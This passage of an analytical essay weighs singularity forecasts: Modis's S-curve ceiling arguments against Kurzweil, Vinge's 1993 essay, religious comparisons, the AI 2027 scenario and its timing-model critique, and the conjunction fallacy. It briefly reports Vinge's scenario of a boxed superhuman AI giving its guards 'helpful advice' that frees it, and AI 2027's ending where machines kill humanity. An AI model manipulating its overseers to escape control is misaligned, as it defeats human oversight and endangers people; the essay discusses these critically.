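| 13% | 14.9% | 1.9% | 7.7 |
| 20% | 25% | 5% | 5 |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 2 |

In his 2012 chapter, Modis describes the gap as a fraction of the ceiling, but his numbers are fractions of the current value. He corrected the description in *Long-term GDP forecasts and the prospects for growth* (2013), which relates the same numbers to the level reached so far.

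In 2012 Modis wrote that most readers would agree that a 15% gap between an exponential and an S-curve is significant, because nobody could then confuse the two. The gap reaches 15% when the S-curve is at 13% of its ceiling. The ceiling is then 7.7 times the current level, which he rounds down to 7. In 2013 he wrote that most readers would agree on 25%, which puts the ceiling at five times the current level.

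Whichever threshold we choose, the calculation gives only a minimum for the ceiling. If the smallest detectable gap is d, a series with no visible bend has a ceiling at least 1 + 1 ÷ d times its current level. That minimum is 7.7 times for a detectable gap of 15%, 21 times for 5%, and 101 times for 1%. More accurate data that still show no bend therefore raise the minimum, but they never give a maximum, because a process at a millionth of its ceiling looks just as exponential as one at a hundredth. Modis himself gave a minimum, writing that there would be "at least a 7-fold increase remaining".

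In practice, the minimum is somewhat lower, because an exponential fitted to real data adjusts to follow part of the S-curve's bend and stays close to it for longer. Modis found that the exponential and S-curve fits for US oil began to separate at about 20% penetration, which would make the minimum about five.

### Where the maximum comes from

Modis used an analogy with infant mortality to set an upper limit on a trend's final size. He says that a tree seedling at less than 10% of its final height is vulnerable to rabbits and trampling, and that a growth process below 10% of its final size "cannot possibly have a serious impact on society". By this reasoning, a trend that already has a serious impact must have reached at least 10% of its final size, so it can grow to at most ten times its current size.

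The seedling example doesn't really support this. A tree is safe from rabbits once it grows beyond their reach, regardless of its final height. A redwood that will grow to 90 metres is 4.5 metres tall at 5% of its final height, well out of a rabbit's reach. Technology probably works the same way, since people feel the effects of the computers they have, whatever share those are of the computers they could one day have.

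Modis also looked for support in three historical cases. He chose a knee for each and calculated how far the process had got by then:

| Process | Knee as a share of the ceiling, 2006 | Knee as a share of the ceiling, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| US oil, total produced so far | 10% | 7% |
| Transistors per Intel chip | 3% | about 12.5% |
| World population | 28% or 8% | 8% |

For oil, Modis put the knee in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses in personal transport. A knee at 7% of the ceiling makes the ceiling 14 times as high as the knee, and this is the upper figure in the 2012 chapter. For population, the percentage depends on whether the "explosion" began around 1950 or in the seventeenth century. Modis says that the cases all support a limit "of the order of 10%", but several of them are below it. His upper figure has also changed, from 100 in 2006, which he had rounded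 up generously from 30, to 10 in his 2011 synopsis, 14 in 2012 and 10 again in 2013. In the 2013 paper he put infant mortality at between 5% and 10% of the ceiling, and 5% would allow a factor of 20.

Modis based his transistor figures on estimates of how many chip generations remained, not on a bend in the data. In 2006 he used Gordon Moore's estimate of five more generations, which allows growth by a factor of up to 2⁵ = 32. In 2012 he used a later estimate of three generations, or 2³ = 8. He then constrained his S-curve to reach its ceiling by the late 2020s. Because he put the ceiling into the fit, transistors can't serve as independent evidence of where ceilings lie.

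He adds that Moore's law had already slowed, from a doubling time of one year in 1965 to two years by 1975. That slowdown can't be part of the S-curve he draws. The percentage growth rate of a logistic curve is proportional to 1 − p, so it falls to half its original value only at the midpoint, when only one doubling remains. But Modis himself says that the number of transistors kept doubling every two years for four decades, an increase of about a million-fold.

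His transistor curve also contradicts the 10% rule. If chips were at 12.5% of their ceiling in 2012 and had been doubling every two years, they were at about 0.03% of it in 1995, eight and a half doublings earlier. Yet computers clearly had a serious impact on society by 1995, the year to which Modis dates the Internet, one of the milestones on his own list. The case for a nearby maximum is therefore weak, even though the mathematics of the minimum is sound.

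A ceiling 14 times higher leaves room for fewer than four doublings, whereas Kurzweil's rate of one a year gives forty between 2005 and 2045, a factor of about a trillion. In 2006 Modis also applied his factor starting from 2045. He doubted that the exponential would continue until then, but supposed that it would, and read from Kurzweil's graph that supercomputers would by then reach 6 × 10²³ operations per second. Allowing less than a hundredfold growth afterwards, he put the final ceiling below 10²⁵, far short of the 10⁵⁰ that Kurzweil eventually expected. (A factor of 100 would allow 6 × 10²⁵.) If we accept the factor, this is a good argument against Kurzweil's 10⁵⁰, but it doesn't count against his forecast for 2045, because it assumes all the growth he expected by that date.

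### US GDP and the quality of fits

Modis's most direct evidence of a slowdown is inflation-adjusted US GDP. Kurzweil had plotted it as an exponential and reported an R² close to 1. Modis objected that a high R² doesn't show that a curve fits. A nearly flat line and a steep one correlate perfectly even though they are far apart. He preferred χ² (chi-square), which takes the squared distance of each data point from the curve, divides it by the square of the point's uncertainty, and adds up the results. A smaller total means a better fit. Modis is right about R², though he later reported an R² value for his own milestone curve.

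For GDP, Modis got a χ² of 1112 with a logistic curve and 3250 with an exponential. The best logistic can't fit worse than the best exponential, because an exponential is a logistic with an infinitely high ceiling. But the logistic has only one more adjustable parameter, three instead of two. If the uncertainties are right and the data points are independent, a useless extra parameter usually lowers χ² by about 1, and here χ² fell by 2138.

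The uncertainties Modis assumed probably aren't right. A good fit should have a χ² close to the number of data points, which would be about 80 for annual US figures starting in 1929. The logistic's χ² of 1112 means that either it also fits badly or the assumed uncertainties were too small. In 2007 Modis had warned that forecasters can only roughly estimate the uncertainties in data like annual revenues. If we enlarge the uncertainties until the logistic has a χ² of 80, the exponential has 234, which is still much worse. Booms and recessions last several years, so the data points aren't independent, which further weakens the result. Even so, the comparison is reasonable evidence that US growth has not kept a constant percentage rate.

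A departure from exponential growth is much weaker evidence for a ceiling than for a slowdown. An economy whose growth slowed from 4% to 2% a year and then stayed at 2% would also depart from a single exponential, but it would never level off. Modis compared the logistic curve only with the exponential, not with growth that slows and then continues at a lower rate.

In his 2013 paper, Modis fitted logistic curves to US GDP per person, once in current dollars and once in constant 2005 dollars, and called both fits excellent. But the 90% confidence interval for the midpoint of the inflation-corrected curve runs from 1991 to 2020, so in 2012 he couldn't be sure that it had passed. The two curves also imply a path for prices, because GDP in current dollars divided by GDP in constant dollars gives the price level. The curves level off at about $63,800 in current dollars and $83,400 in constant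 dollars. If both are right, prices will eventually fall by about 30% from the level that the curves give for 2012. Modis accepted that deflation was coming, but a reader could equally conclude that at least one of the ceilings is too low.

### How poorly early data fix a ceiling

Modis has done more than most forecasters to measure this problem. In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Debecker and Modis fitted about 35,000 curves to simulated data. They found that if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the error on the ceiling is less than 20% with 90% confidence. Data that cover less of the curve give much larger errors. When Modis fitted a curve to world population from the year 0 to 2000, the study's method gave an uncertainty of up to 75% in either direction, again with 90% confidence.

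The ceiling in that fit was 1.75 trillion people, to be reached by the year 2700, so the error range runs from about 0.4 to 3.1 trillion. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis had used population figures for the twentieth century and got a ceiling of 9 billion. The two ceilings differ by a factor of almost 200, far more than the stated error range covers, because the simulations measure how accurately a program can recover an S-curve from data that follow one. They don't test whether a single S-curve is the right model, or which centuries to include. Modis used steps of fifty years for the longer fit, which hides the recent slowdown.

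The longer fit also conflicts with Modis's infant mortality rule. Six billion people are only 0.3% of 1.75 trillion, so by that rule population growth could not yet have had a serious impact on society. (Modis gives the share as 23%, which would require about 400 billion people.) He said that a forecast for 2700 suited fiction more than science, but also defended it. The Italian physicist Cesare Marchetti had calculated that the Earth could support about a trillion people, and Modis argued that if no fundamental law prevents this, it will eventually happen.

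Another difficulty, which Modis described in 2007, is that all fitting programs are biased towards a low ceiling, and errors in the data make the bias worse. To compensate, he usually makes several fits with different weights on the data and keeps the one with the highest ceiling, within reason. His forecast for American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later. He also wrote that he had seen excellent fits "invalidated by later data".

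Modis was most explicit about the problem when he wrote about China and India. He couldn't distinguish the growth of their GDP per person from an exponential, and he said it wasn't realistic to establish uncertainties for the ceilings. He fell back on his limits of five to ten times the current level. Kurzweil's curve for computing power per dollar has the same problem, so if the data can't determine a ceiling for China, they can't determine one for computing either. The upper limit again depends entirely on infant mortality.

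### Does society restrain runaway trends?

Modis also claims that society protects itself from trends that get out of hand, often without anyone intending it. His main example is road deaths in the United States. Annual deaths rose until the mid-1920s and then stayed near 24 per 100,000 people for over sixty years, despite a huge increase in the number of cars. He thinks society tolerates a certain level of deaths and reacts when the number rises above it. In his view, Ralph Nader's campaign for car safety in the 1960s was a response to a temporary peak, and somebody else would have started it if Nader hadn't.

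The stability is striking, but the explanation is hard to test, since Modis can count any successful reform as society's reaction and any failed one as unnecessary. His other examples are AIDS, nuclear power and the slowing of world population growth. With cars, AIDS and nuclear power, people could see deaths or accidents and had a reason to act. Modis says population growth slowed mainly because people with rising living standards found things they would rather do than have children. Cheaper computing gives most people neither kind of reason to hold back, so they buy more of it. If machines began to cause obvious harm, people might well restrain them, but this would be a political decision, and nobody could predict its timing from a growth curve.

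### Kurzweil's reply to Malthus

Kurzweil had answered the argument about ceilings before Modis made it. His 2005 book has a section called "The Criticism from Malthus", named after the economist who warned that population would outgrow its food supply. Alan reprints it in *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)*, a post on the website LifeArchitect. Kurzweil begins with the standard example of rabbits in Australia, which multiply until the land can't feed any more, and agrees that human population is also approaching a limit. He argues that information technology has a comparable limit, but won't reach it until after the changes he predicts have taken place.

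His reason is that a calculation needs extremely little matter and energy. A computer that reused the energy of each step would need fresh energy only to correct errors and send out results. He estimates that one kilogram of matter, optimally organised and kept cool, could perform about 10⁴² calculations per second, some 10¹⁶ times as many as all biological brains alive today. If allowed to get hot, it could be up to 10⁸ times faster. He estimates that the solar system's matter and energy could support at least 10⁷⁰ calculations per second.

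These physical limits leave a great deal of room for growth, but they don't show that anybody can build such machines or would pay for them. Modis expects computing power to fall short of 10⁵⁰ by a factor of at least 10²⁵, mostly because people won't want more, just as they no longer ask for faster cars or thinner pocket calculators. This is a plausible objection to the most extreme forecasts. But falling short by a factor of 10²⁵ would still leave 10²⁵, which is above the 6 × 10²³ that Modis read from Kurzweil's graph for 2045. Demand would have to run short much earlier to prevent Kurzweil's singularity.

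Kurzweil also says that growth continues after one technology reaches its limit. Each technology follows an S-curve, and the curves together form an exponential. Computing has already moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, then to vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. As each approached its limit, researchers had more reason to develop the next. Kurzweil expected the shrinking of transistors on flat chips to end within two decades and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

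### Is there a larger S-curve around the small ones?

Modis answers that the successive S-curves are parts of a larger one. In *Fractal aspects of natural growth* (1994), he suggests that any growth process divides into smaller processes of the same shape, and illustrates this with computer sales at Digital Equipment Corporation. He gives two more examples in the 2012 chapter. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four phases over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. In both cases, a larger S-curve describes the whole process.

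Modis also offers a way to find a technology's position on the large curve. The small curves within it are longest around its middle and shorter towards both ends. If product names on the boxes at a computer factory change three times as often as they used to, a worker on the loading dock could conclude that the technology is about 87% exhausted. Modis applied the method to Microsoft Windows. Windows XP lasted longest and its successors were replaced sooner, so he estimated that Windows would be between 69% and 80% exhausted by 2012.

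Kurzweil also predicts shorter product cycles, because he thinks accelerating progress makes new technologies replace old ones more quickly. The size of the steps is therefore a better test. In Modis's scheme, steps get both shorter and smaller after the midpoint of the enclosing curve. Computing hasn't followed that pattern so far. Integrated circuits have lasted longer and added far more computing power than relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors combined. In Modis's scheme, steps that are getting longer and larger belong to the first half of the curve.

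If small S-curves can combine into a larger one that encloses them, there is also no obvious reason why several of those larger curves couldn't combine in turn. Modis considers this possible for population, where his ceiling of 9 billion might be a step toward a trillion. He also suggests that a new sequence of S-curves for microchips might begin around 2030. An enclosing curve therefore implies that growth must end at some point, which Kurzweil already accepts, but not that it will end soon.

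In his 2011 synopsis, Modis makes a more specific claim that can be checked, which is that successive S-curves have periods of slow growth between them, in which "things" reorganise themselves. Whether this happens depends on how much higher each ceiling is than the last. Under the rule Modis gives for an ideal handover, the new technology is at 3% of its ceiling when the old one is at about 90%. If the two have the same ceiling and steepness, their combined growth at that moment is a little under half as fast as it was at the old one's midpoint, so there is a clear lull. If the new ceiling is a thousand times higher, the new technology is already 33 times as large as the old one at that point, and there is no lull. Kurzweil's smooth exponential therefore requires each new technology to have a far higher ceiling than the last. That has been true of computing, but the mathematics does not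 guarantee that it will continue.

### The responses printed in 2012

*Singularity Hypotheses* includes responses by Vinge and Kurzweil to Modis's chapter. Vinge's is two paragraphs long and friendly. He liked the essay's cosmic scale and said he had only intuition and hope about what happens on such scales. To him, the critical question was what level of computation and software is enough for superhuman intelligence, and whether progress will reach that level. Leaving aside catastrophes such as nuclear war, he thought "a singularity-free future might be the most bizarre outcome of all".

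Vinge gives no figures to support his optimism, but his question exposes the main weakness in Modis's argument. A singularity in Vinge's sense requires machines to reach superhuman intelligence, and growth can take them past that point before it levels off. To rule out a singularity, Modis would have to show that growth will stop short of it. A factor of 7 to 14 doesn't show this unless we also know how far today's machines are from superhuman intelligence, and Modis gives no estimate.

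Kurzweil replied much more angrily. He accused Modis of attacking a "straw man", the claim that every exponential goes on forever, and listed five sections of his book that discuss S-curves. Modis had made this charge more plausible by admitting in his 2006 review that he got fed up with the 650-page book around page 150 and stopped reading. But the charge isn't entirely fair to the 2012 chapter, which mentions "The Criticism from Malthus" by name and answers the point about successive technologies with the enclosing S-curve. Kurzweil dismissed that answer as irrelevant and didn't explain why an enclosing curve couldn't level off before 2045.

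Kurzweil's reply about the examples was stronger. He wrote that the law of accelerating returns concerns the price-performance and capacity of information technologies, so car accidents, AIDS, population, nuclear power and GDP have no bearing on it. He also rejected the number of Internet users as a measure, since the number of people doing anything must level off, and would count bits, or bits per dollar, instead. For computers, he would count calculations per second per constant dollar rather than transistors on a chip. This answers most of Modis's examples, but GDP is a partial exception because Kurzweil had put a graph of its exponential growth in his own book.

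If the law covers only the measures that have kept growing, Kurzweil may be choosing only the successes. The LessWrong post *review of kurzweil the singularity is near* says that many technologies have violated the law and that Kurzweil doesn't mention them. Modis has the opposite problem, since he took his cases from processes that had levelled off or that he expected to level off soon. Neither man began with a complete list of technologies and counted how many slowed down.

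Kurzweil's best evidence is the record of computing power per dollar, which he says had grown for well over a century across several technologies and was speeding up. His graph runs to 2008. It is a strong answer to the claim that a slowdown had already begun, but as evidence about the ceiling it has the same limitation as Modis's data. If a gap of 15% would be visible on the graph, the absence of a bend means only that the ceiling is at least 7.7 times the last value plotted. Kurzweil bases his prediction of a further "trillions fold" improvement on the physics of computation, and the graph neither confirms it nor rules it out.

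Finally, Kurzweil objected to Modis's statement that believers in the singularity measure intelligence by speed of calculation. He pointed to the hundred or so pages on software in his book, and called fast hardware necessary but not sufficient. He also quoted a report by President Obama's council of science advisers, which cites a production-planning problem studied by the mathematician Martin Grötschel. Solving it would have taken 82 years with the computers and methods of 1988, but took about one minute in 2003. Of that 43-million-fold speedup, a factor of about 1,000 came from better processors and about 43,000 from better algorithms. The example shows that computers can keep improving even if chips stop getting faster. But it concerns one kind of problem, with a precise definition and a checkable answer, so it is not evidence that software in general is improving at that rate.

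## How forecast and fiction are combined in the singularity texts

Hofstadter objected that singularity forecasters blend good ideas with bad ones, and Modis wrote in 2012 that Kurzweil and his followers indulge in "some sort of pseudo-science". This complaint is about how the forecasters write, so better curves would not resolve it. The evidence for it is in their texts.

### What Vinge took from science fiction

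Vinge's 1993 essay ends with a list of thirty sources, nine of which are fiction. The alphabetical list includes Frank Herbert's *Dune* and two of Vinge's own stories alongside work by the physicist Roger Penrose and a paper on nerve electrodes. In one entry, Vinge asks for help finding the source of a rule he remembered Good proposing, that you should treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you.

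Most of the fiction only illustrates a point. Vinge mentions *Dune* for its laws against thinking machines, and a story by Larry Niven for its picture of an immortal mind that repeats like a tape loop. His argument would be just as strong without them. But he also uses the experience of science fiction writers as evidence. He says they could once set their galactic empires millions of years ahead, and now they run into "an opaque wall across the future" much sooner. This is weak evidence, since a writer who has heard about the singularity will find the far future harder to imagine whether or not one is coming.

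In *Terrible Angels*, a survey of the singularity in science fiction, Damien Broderick (2012) also stresses this opacity. His account of the writer G. Harry Stine should make us cautious about enthusiasts who judge fiction by their own forecasts. Stine published an article called "Science Fiction is Too Conservative" in 1961 and another in 1985 saying it still was. When Broderick asked him in 1996, Stine gave the same answer and ignored his own projections, which Broderick calls wildly optimistic and wrong.

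Vinge's main arguments don't depend on the novels. He reports on a workshop in August 1992, where most participants thought computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power. Some thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of it. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assume, in which case the machines could be ten billion times too weak. Vinge concedes that if this last group was right, the singularity might never happen.

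Vinge also argues that nobody could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He describes a prisoner whose guards think a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner is about half a minute for them. Vinge thinks that within a few of the prisoner's years, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set him free. The situation is as invented as anything in *Dune*, but a reader can check the reasoning. The weak step is probably the assumption that the guards will act on the advice.

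Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* complains that science fiction writers tend to skip the moment when a machine becomes conscious, citing Vinge's 1981 novella *True Names* as an example. Vinge's essay has the same gap. He expects the software to take many false starts, then skips to the researchers' astonishment when they succeed, inventing a line of dialogue for them: "But all our previous models were catatonic!" Apart from a joke about tweaking parameters, he doesn't describe what they did differently.

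### One passage, sentence by sentence

Near the start of the essay, Vinge moves from computer hardware to a novel within three paragraphs. The table paraphrases him in the same order.

| Claim | Kind | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware has improved along a steady curve for decades. | Measured fact | Data in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec |
| Largely because of this trend, greater-than-human intelligence will arrive within thirty years. | Extrapolation | The curve, plus an assumption that hardware leads to intelligence |
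| When such intelligence drives progress, progress will be much faster. | Conditional argument | Reasoning |
| That progress could include still more intelligent minds, built in less time. | Conditional argument | Reasoning close to Good's |
| People solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. | Fact with a rough number | No source |
| The new era will differ from the human past as much as we differ from animals. | Conditional argument | Analogy |
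| Developments that people expected in a million years will probably come in the next century. | Extrapolation | No data |
| The major changes might take only hours. | Invention | Greg Bear's novel *Blood Music* |

Only the first claim rests on a series of measurements. The step from the first claim to the second is the weakest, because a graph of hardware can't show when somebody will write the software, and Vinge later says that writing it will be tricky. The next two arguments are conditional and don't depend on the hardware curve being right. The last two claims, which are about speed, have the least support.

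Vinge signals most of these changes. He writes "I believe" before the thirty-year forecast, calls the comparison with animals an analogy, and credits Bear with the picture of a change within hours. A careful reader can therefore separate the parts, but someone reading quickly will probably remember a single progression from a measured curve to the end of the human era.

### Charts, dialogues and distant dates

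Kurzweil mixes forecast and fiction on a larger scale in *The Singularity Is Near*. The charts that Modis criticises are on pages 17 to 20, 79 and 98. By page 325, Kurzweil is describing people who exist as software, live on the Web and project bodies when they want them. He includes invented conversations between these passages and at the ends of chapters. The speakers include Charles Darwin, Sigmund Freud, the machine-breaker Ned Ludd, and a woman called Molly, who appears in both 2004 and 2104.

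The Molly of 2004 is useful because she raises objections that a reader might have. The Molly of 2104 can describe life after the singularity as something she remembers, a kind of testimony that charts cannot provide.

Dialogue also makes it harder to tell how seriously Kurzweil means a claim. On page 375, in a joking exchange with Bill Gates about founding a new religion, he says that the universe will "wake up" once intelligence has saturated its matter and energy, and that this is about as close to God as he can imagine. But he makes much the same claim elsewhere in his own voice. Maisonneuve (2010), a Canadian magazine, quotes his book on turning the universe's "dumb matter" into "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence". The magazine adds that Edmund Burke used "sublime" for a mixture of awe and terror, and describes that meaning as well suited to the singularity. A graph of twentieth-century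 calculators provides little evidence for such claims about the future of the universe.

Modis also noticed that Kurzweil's book borrows authority by quoting famous scientists, usually on some general truth and not in support of the singularity. It quotes Hofstadter's musing that our brains may be too weak to understand themselves, which is nearly the opposite of Kurzweil's view. Modis adds that von Neumann spoke only of "the appearance" of approaching a singularity, and takes this as a hint that it was an illusion. Modis is right about Hofstadter, but the von Neumann quotation doesn't settle anything, since it's a colleague's paraphrase of a conversation and "appearance" may just be caution.

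Modis himself sometimes crosses from science into fiction. In the same chapter he promised to concentrate on the near future, because horizons of several hundred years are better suited to "the writer's urge for sci-fi prose". Yet he also published the population forecast for 2700 that he admitted was closer to fiction. His paper on entropy lists future milestones for 2146, 2270 and 2515. He gets 2515 by dividing 1 by a predicted change of 0.0041 and adding the result, about 244 years, to 2270. Rounding the predicted change to four decimal places can shift the date by about three years either way, even if the curve is right. An extrapolation to a single year five centuries away isn't much more reliable than Kurzweil's later chapters, although Modis shows more clearly how he got the number.

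### The comparison with religion

Cory Doctorow interviewed Kurzweil for the science fiction magazine *Asimov's* and wrote in the resulting article, *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*, that he couldn't tell whether the singularity was a technical or a spiritual belief system. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, later argued in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI* that Kurzweil and Moravec follow the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In those texts, believers feel out of place in a corrupt world, expect God to replace it with a better one, and hope to live there in purified bodies. In Kurzweil and Moravec's version, computers bring about the better world and software replaces flesh.

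The philosopher Diane Proudfoot makes a more critical comparison in *Singularity Hypotheses*, the collection edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, where she calls the outlook of Kurzweil, Moravec and others "techno-supernaturalism". She compares Kurzweil's advice to look at the singularity as one would at the sun, from the corner of the eye, with St Anselm's statement that the light in which God dwells is too bright to look at. The medieval rabbi Maimonides said that nobody on earth can comprehend the bliss of the world to come, and Proudfoot finds the same idea in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of a joy that "you cannot fathom". But that phrase comes from Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", which he wrote in the voice of an imaginary posthuman, so Proudfoot is partly treating a character's words as a prediction.

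Proudfoot's better argument concerns the promise of immortality. Kurzweil believes that a person is a pattern of information, which could survive in a computer after the brain dies. Proudfoot objects that somebody could make two copies. If the dead person is identical to both a copy on the Web and a copy in a robot near another star, the copies must be identical to each other. One person would then be in two places, having different experiences. Moravec accepts that the copies would gradually become different people, but Proudfoot replies that this only postpones the contradiction.

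Kurzweil concedes that a copy made while he was still alive would not be him, yet says that his "personal philosophy" is based on patterns. Proudfoot counts this as faith, in Voltaire's sense of believing what appears to our understanding to be false. That seems a little harsh, since philosophers often keep a theory while they look for a way around a paradox. Francis Heylighen, who responded to her in the same volume, agreed with her about the religious parallels but thought she relied too much on logical puzzles. He held that continuity makes someone the same person over time, so gradually replacing body parts with electronics might preserve someone, while recreating a mind decades after death would not.

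These difficulties count against uploading and resurrection but not against Good's intelligence explosion, which doesn't require anybody to live on as software. Proudfoot also suggests that the singularity may appeal to people because it eases their fear of death, but she accepts that this doesn't show the idea to be false. An idea's origin in fiction doesn't show it to be false either. The physicist Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs in 1932, a year before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. But many other weapons imagined by novelists never worked, so each idea needs its own evidence.

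Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello ask for that evidence in the next chapter of Eden and colleagues' book. They compare belief in the singularity with belief in the resurrection of Jesus, because both events are momentous, unseen and far away in time. They allow up to a century for machines to become vastly more intelligent than people, but still find neither a proof nor enough empirical evidence that this will happen. They call the believers fideists, people who believe on faith, but don't conclude that the singularity won't happen.

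They point out that human minds might be more powerful than any ordinary computer, in which case programs could never equal them. This possibility only shows that human-level AI isn't certain, and a forecaster doesn't have to claim that it is. Their better complaint is that they searched the believers' writings for an account of how superhuman intelligence differs from human intelligence and found none.

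Vinge answered in a response printed after the chapter. He defined at least a weak kind of superhuman intelligence as a machine that passes Turing's test of humanlike conversation and then runs much faster. The three philosophers had proposed as a milestone a program that writes other programs from a simple mathematical description. Vinge thought this looked feasible in 2012, and language models now do it routinely. He argued that people can rarely combine proof and experiment when they discuss future technology, so they should consider several scenarios and watch for symptoms and benchmarks that show which one is happening. He didn't mind if some of those involved had a little faith, since entrepreneurs without any would produce fewer failures but also fewer inventions.

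*Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places talk about the singularity on the border between what the philosopher Karl Popper called prophecy, a forecast of an event people can't prevent, and technological prediction, a forecast of what will happen if they take certain steps. Vinge's essay contains both. His claim that the singularity will happen if it can, whatever governments do, is prophecy. But he also proposes projects that anyone could try, such as letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. Garry Kasparov played a match of that kind in 1998.

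### AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027* follows Vinge's advice more closely than his own essay did. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published it in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the material to make it more engaging. In the story, an imaginary company called OpenBrain builds increasingly capable systems. The story then splits into two endings, one in which people slow down and keep control of the machines and another in which they race ahead and the machines kill them.

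Separate papers contain the quantitative models. One estimates when a "superhuman coder" will exist, meaning an AI that can do the programming of a leading company's best engineers faster and more cheaply. The story puts this in March 2027. Another paper estimates how much AI systems will speed up AI research, and the story uses these estimates too. By early 2026, for instance, OpenBrain's algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI assistance. The authors invented the spies, the worried officials and the close committee vote to be plausible, without basing them on a model. A chapter can therefore contain both a modelled number and an invented meeting.

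The physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the timing model in June 2025. The model used an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In one version, each doubling of this horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 5 months, the next takes 4.5, then 4.05, and the infinite series adds up to 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in just over four years, whether it starts at an hour or a second. A hyperbola has the same feature of reaching infinity on a fixed date, and titotal argued that neither the data nor the reasons given for it justified including it in the model.

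Lifland accepted some of the corrections and revised the model, but defended the shape of the curve. A machine that can do any task a person can, however long, has no upper limit on its horizon, so if such machines ever arrive, the doublings must eventually speed up. This is a good reason to expect some acceleration, but it doesn't justify choosing 10% or starting the acceleration now. The authors also gave weight to an ordinary exponential, and in December 2025 they released a new model with later dates.

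Other criticism concerned the story. Ali Farhadi, head of the Allen Institute for AI, told the *New York Times* that the forecast didn't seem to be grounded in scientific evidence. Titotal didn't mind rough models or science fiction sketches, but objected to people basing important decisions on them. The authors defended the story by arguing that writing out a concrete future forces a forecaster to fill gaps that an abstract forecast leaves open. They offered prizes for rival scenarios. They also said that 2027 was not their average expectation, and Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 by the time the story appeared.

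The defence has some merit, because a writer who puts a superhuman coder in March 2027 has to decide how many chips the company owns by then, who knows about the system, and whether a rival can steal it. A reader who disagrees can point to the month where the story goes wrong. Readers can't do that with Vinge's "month or two (or a day or two)" after the first superhuman machine.

The scenario's dates also let readers check its predictions. In early 2026 the authors compared its predictions for 2025 with actual events and found that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later said the figure was "more like 75%". If we count from publication and assume a constant pace, 65% would delay the superhuman coder from March 2027 to about March 2028, and 75% to about November 2027.

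This is a better test than most singularity forecasts have faced, though the authors scored their own forecast. It covers the least controversial part of the scenario. The disputed claims are about what happens after machines take over the research, and a good score for 2025 is only slight evidence for those.

### Why detail persuades

A detailed story can seem more likely than it is, and grading can't remove this disadvantage. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment with professional forecasters. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, even though an invasion followed by a break can't be more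 likely than a break for any reason. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made the story easier to believe.

The physicist Michael Nielsen split Vinge's forecast into three steps, shown in the first three rows below. The other rows add the kind of detail a scenario writer needs. The percentages are invented for the example, and each is the chance of a step if all the earlier steps have happened.

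| Step | Chance of this step | Chance of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| People build human-level machines within a century. | 80% | 80% |
| The machines rapidly make themselves far more intelligent. | 60% | 48% |
| The world changes beyond recognition. | 70% | 34% |
| An American company builds the first such machine. | 70% | 24% |
| It does so in one particular year. | 15% | 3.5% |
| A committee narrowly votes to keep the machine running. | 40% | 1.4% |

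Bringsjord and his co-authors say that an argument is only as strong as its weakest link, but a chain of uncertain steps is weaker than that. The weakest of Nielsen's three steps has a 60% chance of being true, while the chance that all three are true is only 34%. By the last row, the story has a company, a date and a tense meeting. These details probably make it more gripping than the first three rows, but it is 24 times less likely.

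Critics can misuse this arithmetic too. The 1.4% is the chance of one exact story. The first three steps also occur in many other stories, with different companies, years and votes, so the chance of those steps is still 34%. A reader's opinion of the committee vote in *AI 2027* is therefore no reason to become more or less confident in the superhuman coder. A critic could also make almost any forecast look hopeless by splitting it into enough steps and giving each a modest chance, without asking how likely the later steps become once the earlier ones have happened.

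## Hofstadter's judgement in 2007 and his change of view in 2023

Hofstadter was an obvious expert to ask which claims about the singularity to believe. He had been programming since he was fifteen, had spent decades building models of thought, and had debated Kurzweil in public. Until at least 2008 he thought human-level AI was a long way off. In June 2023 he said it might be only a few years away, and that the thought depressed him.

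### The symposium of 2000

Kurzweil, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and Moravec, in *Robot*, both claimed that computers would surpass people within a century. Hofstadter's interest began with these two books, and he was struck by how respectfully reviewers treated them. For example, Casti (1999) wrote in his *Nature* review, *Exit Homo sapiens, stage left*, that if the books' thesis was right, our species' time as the leading intellectual force on Earth was almost over.

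Hofstadter discussed this reception in a long article, "Moore's Law, Artificial Evolution, and the Fate of Humanity", published in *Perspectives on Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2005). He wrote that serious readers would have had little reason to notice such wild-sounding claims if the authors hadn't had excellent credentials and good reviews. The philosopher Colin McGinn, who reviewed both books for the *New York Times*, questioned what they said about consciousness. Hofstadter thought their extraordinary technical claims needed checking too, but that McGinn had accepted them more or less at face value.

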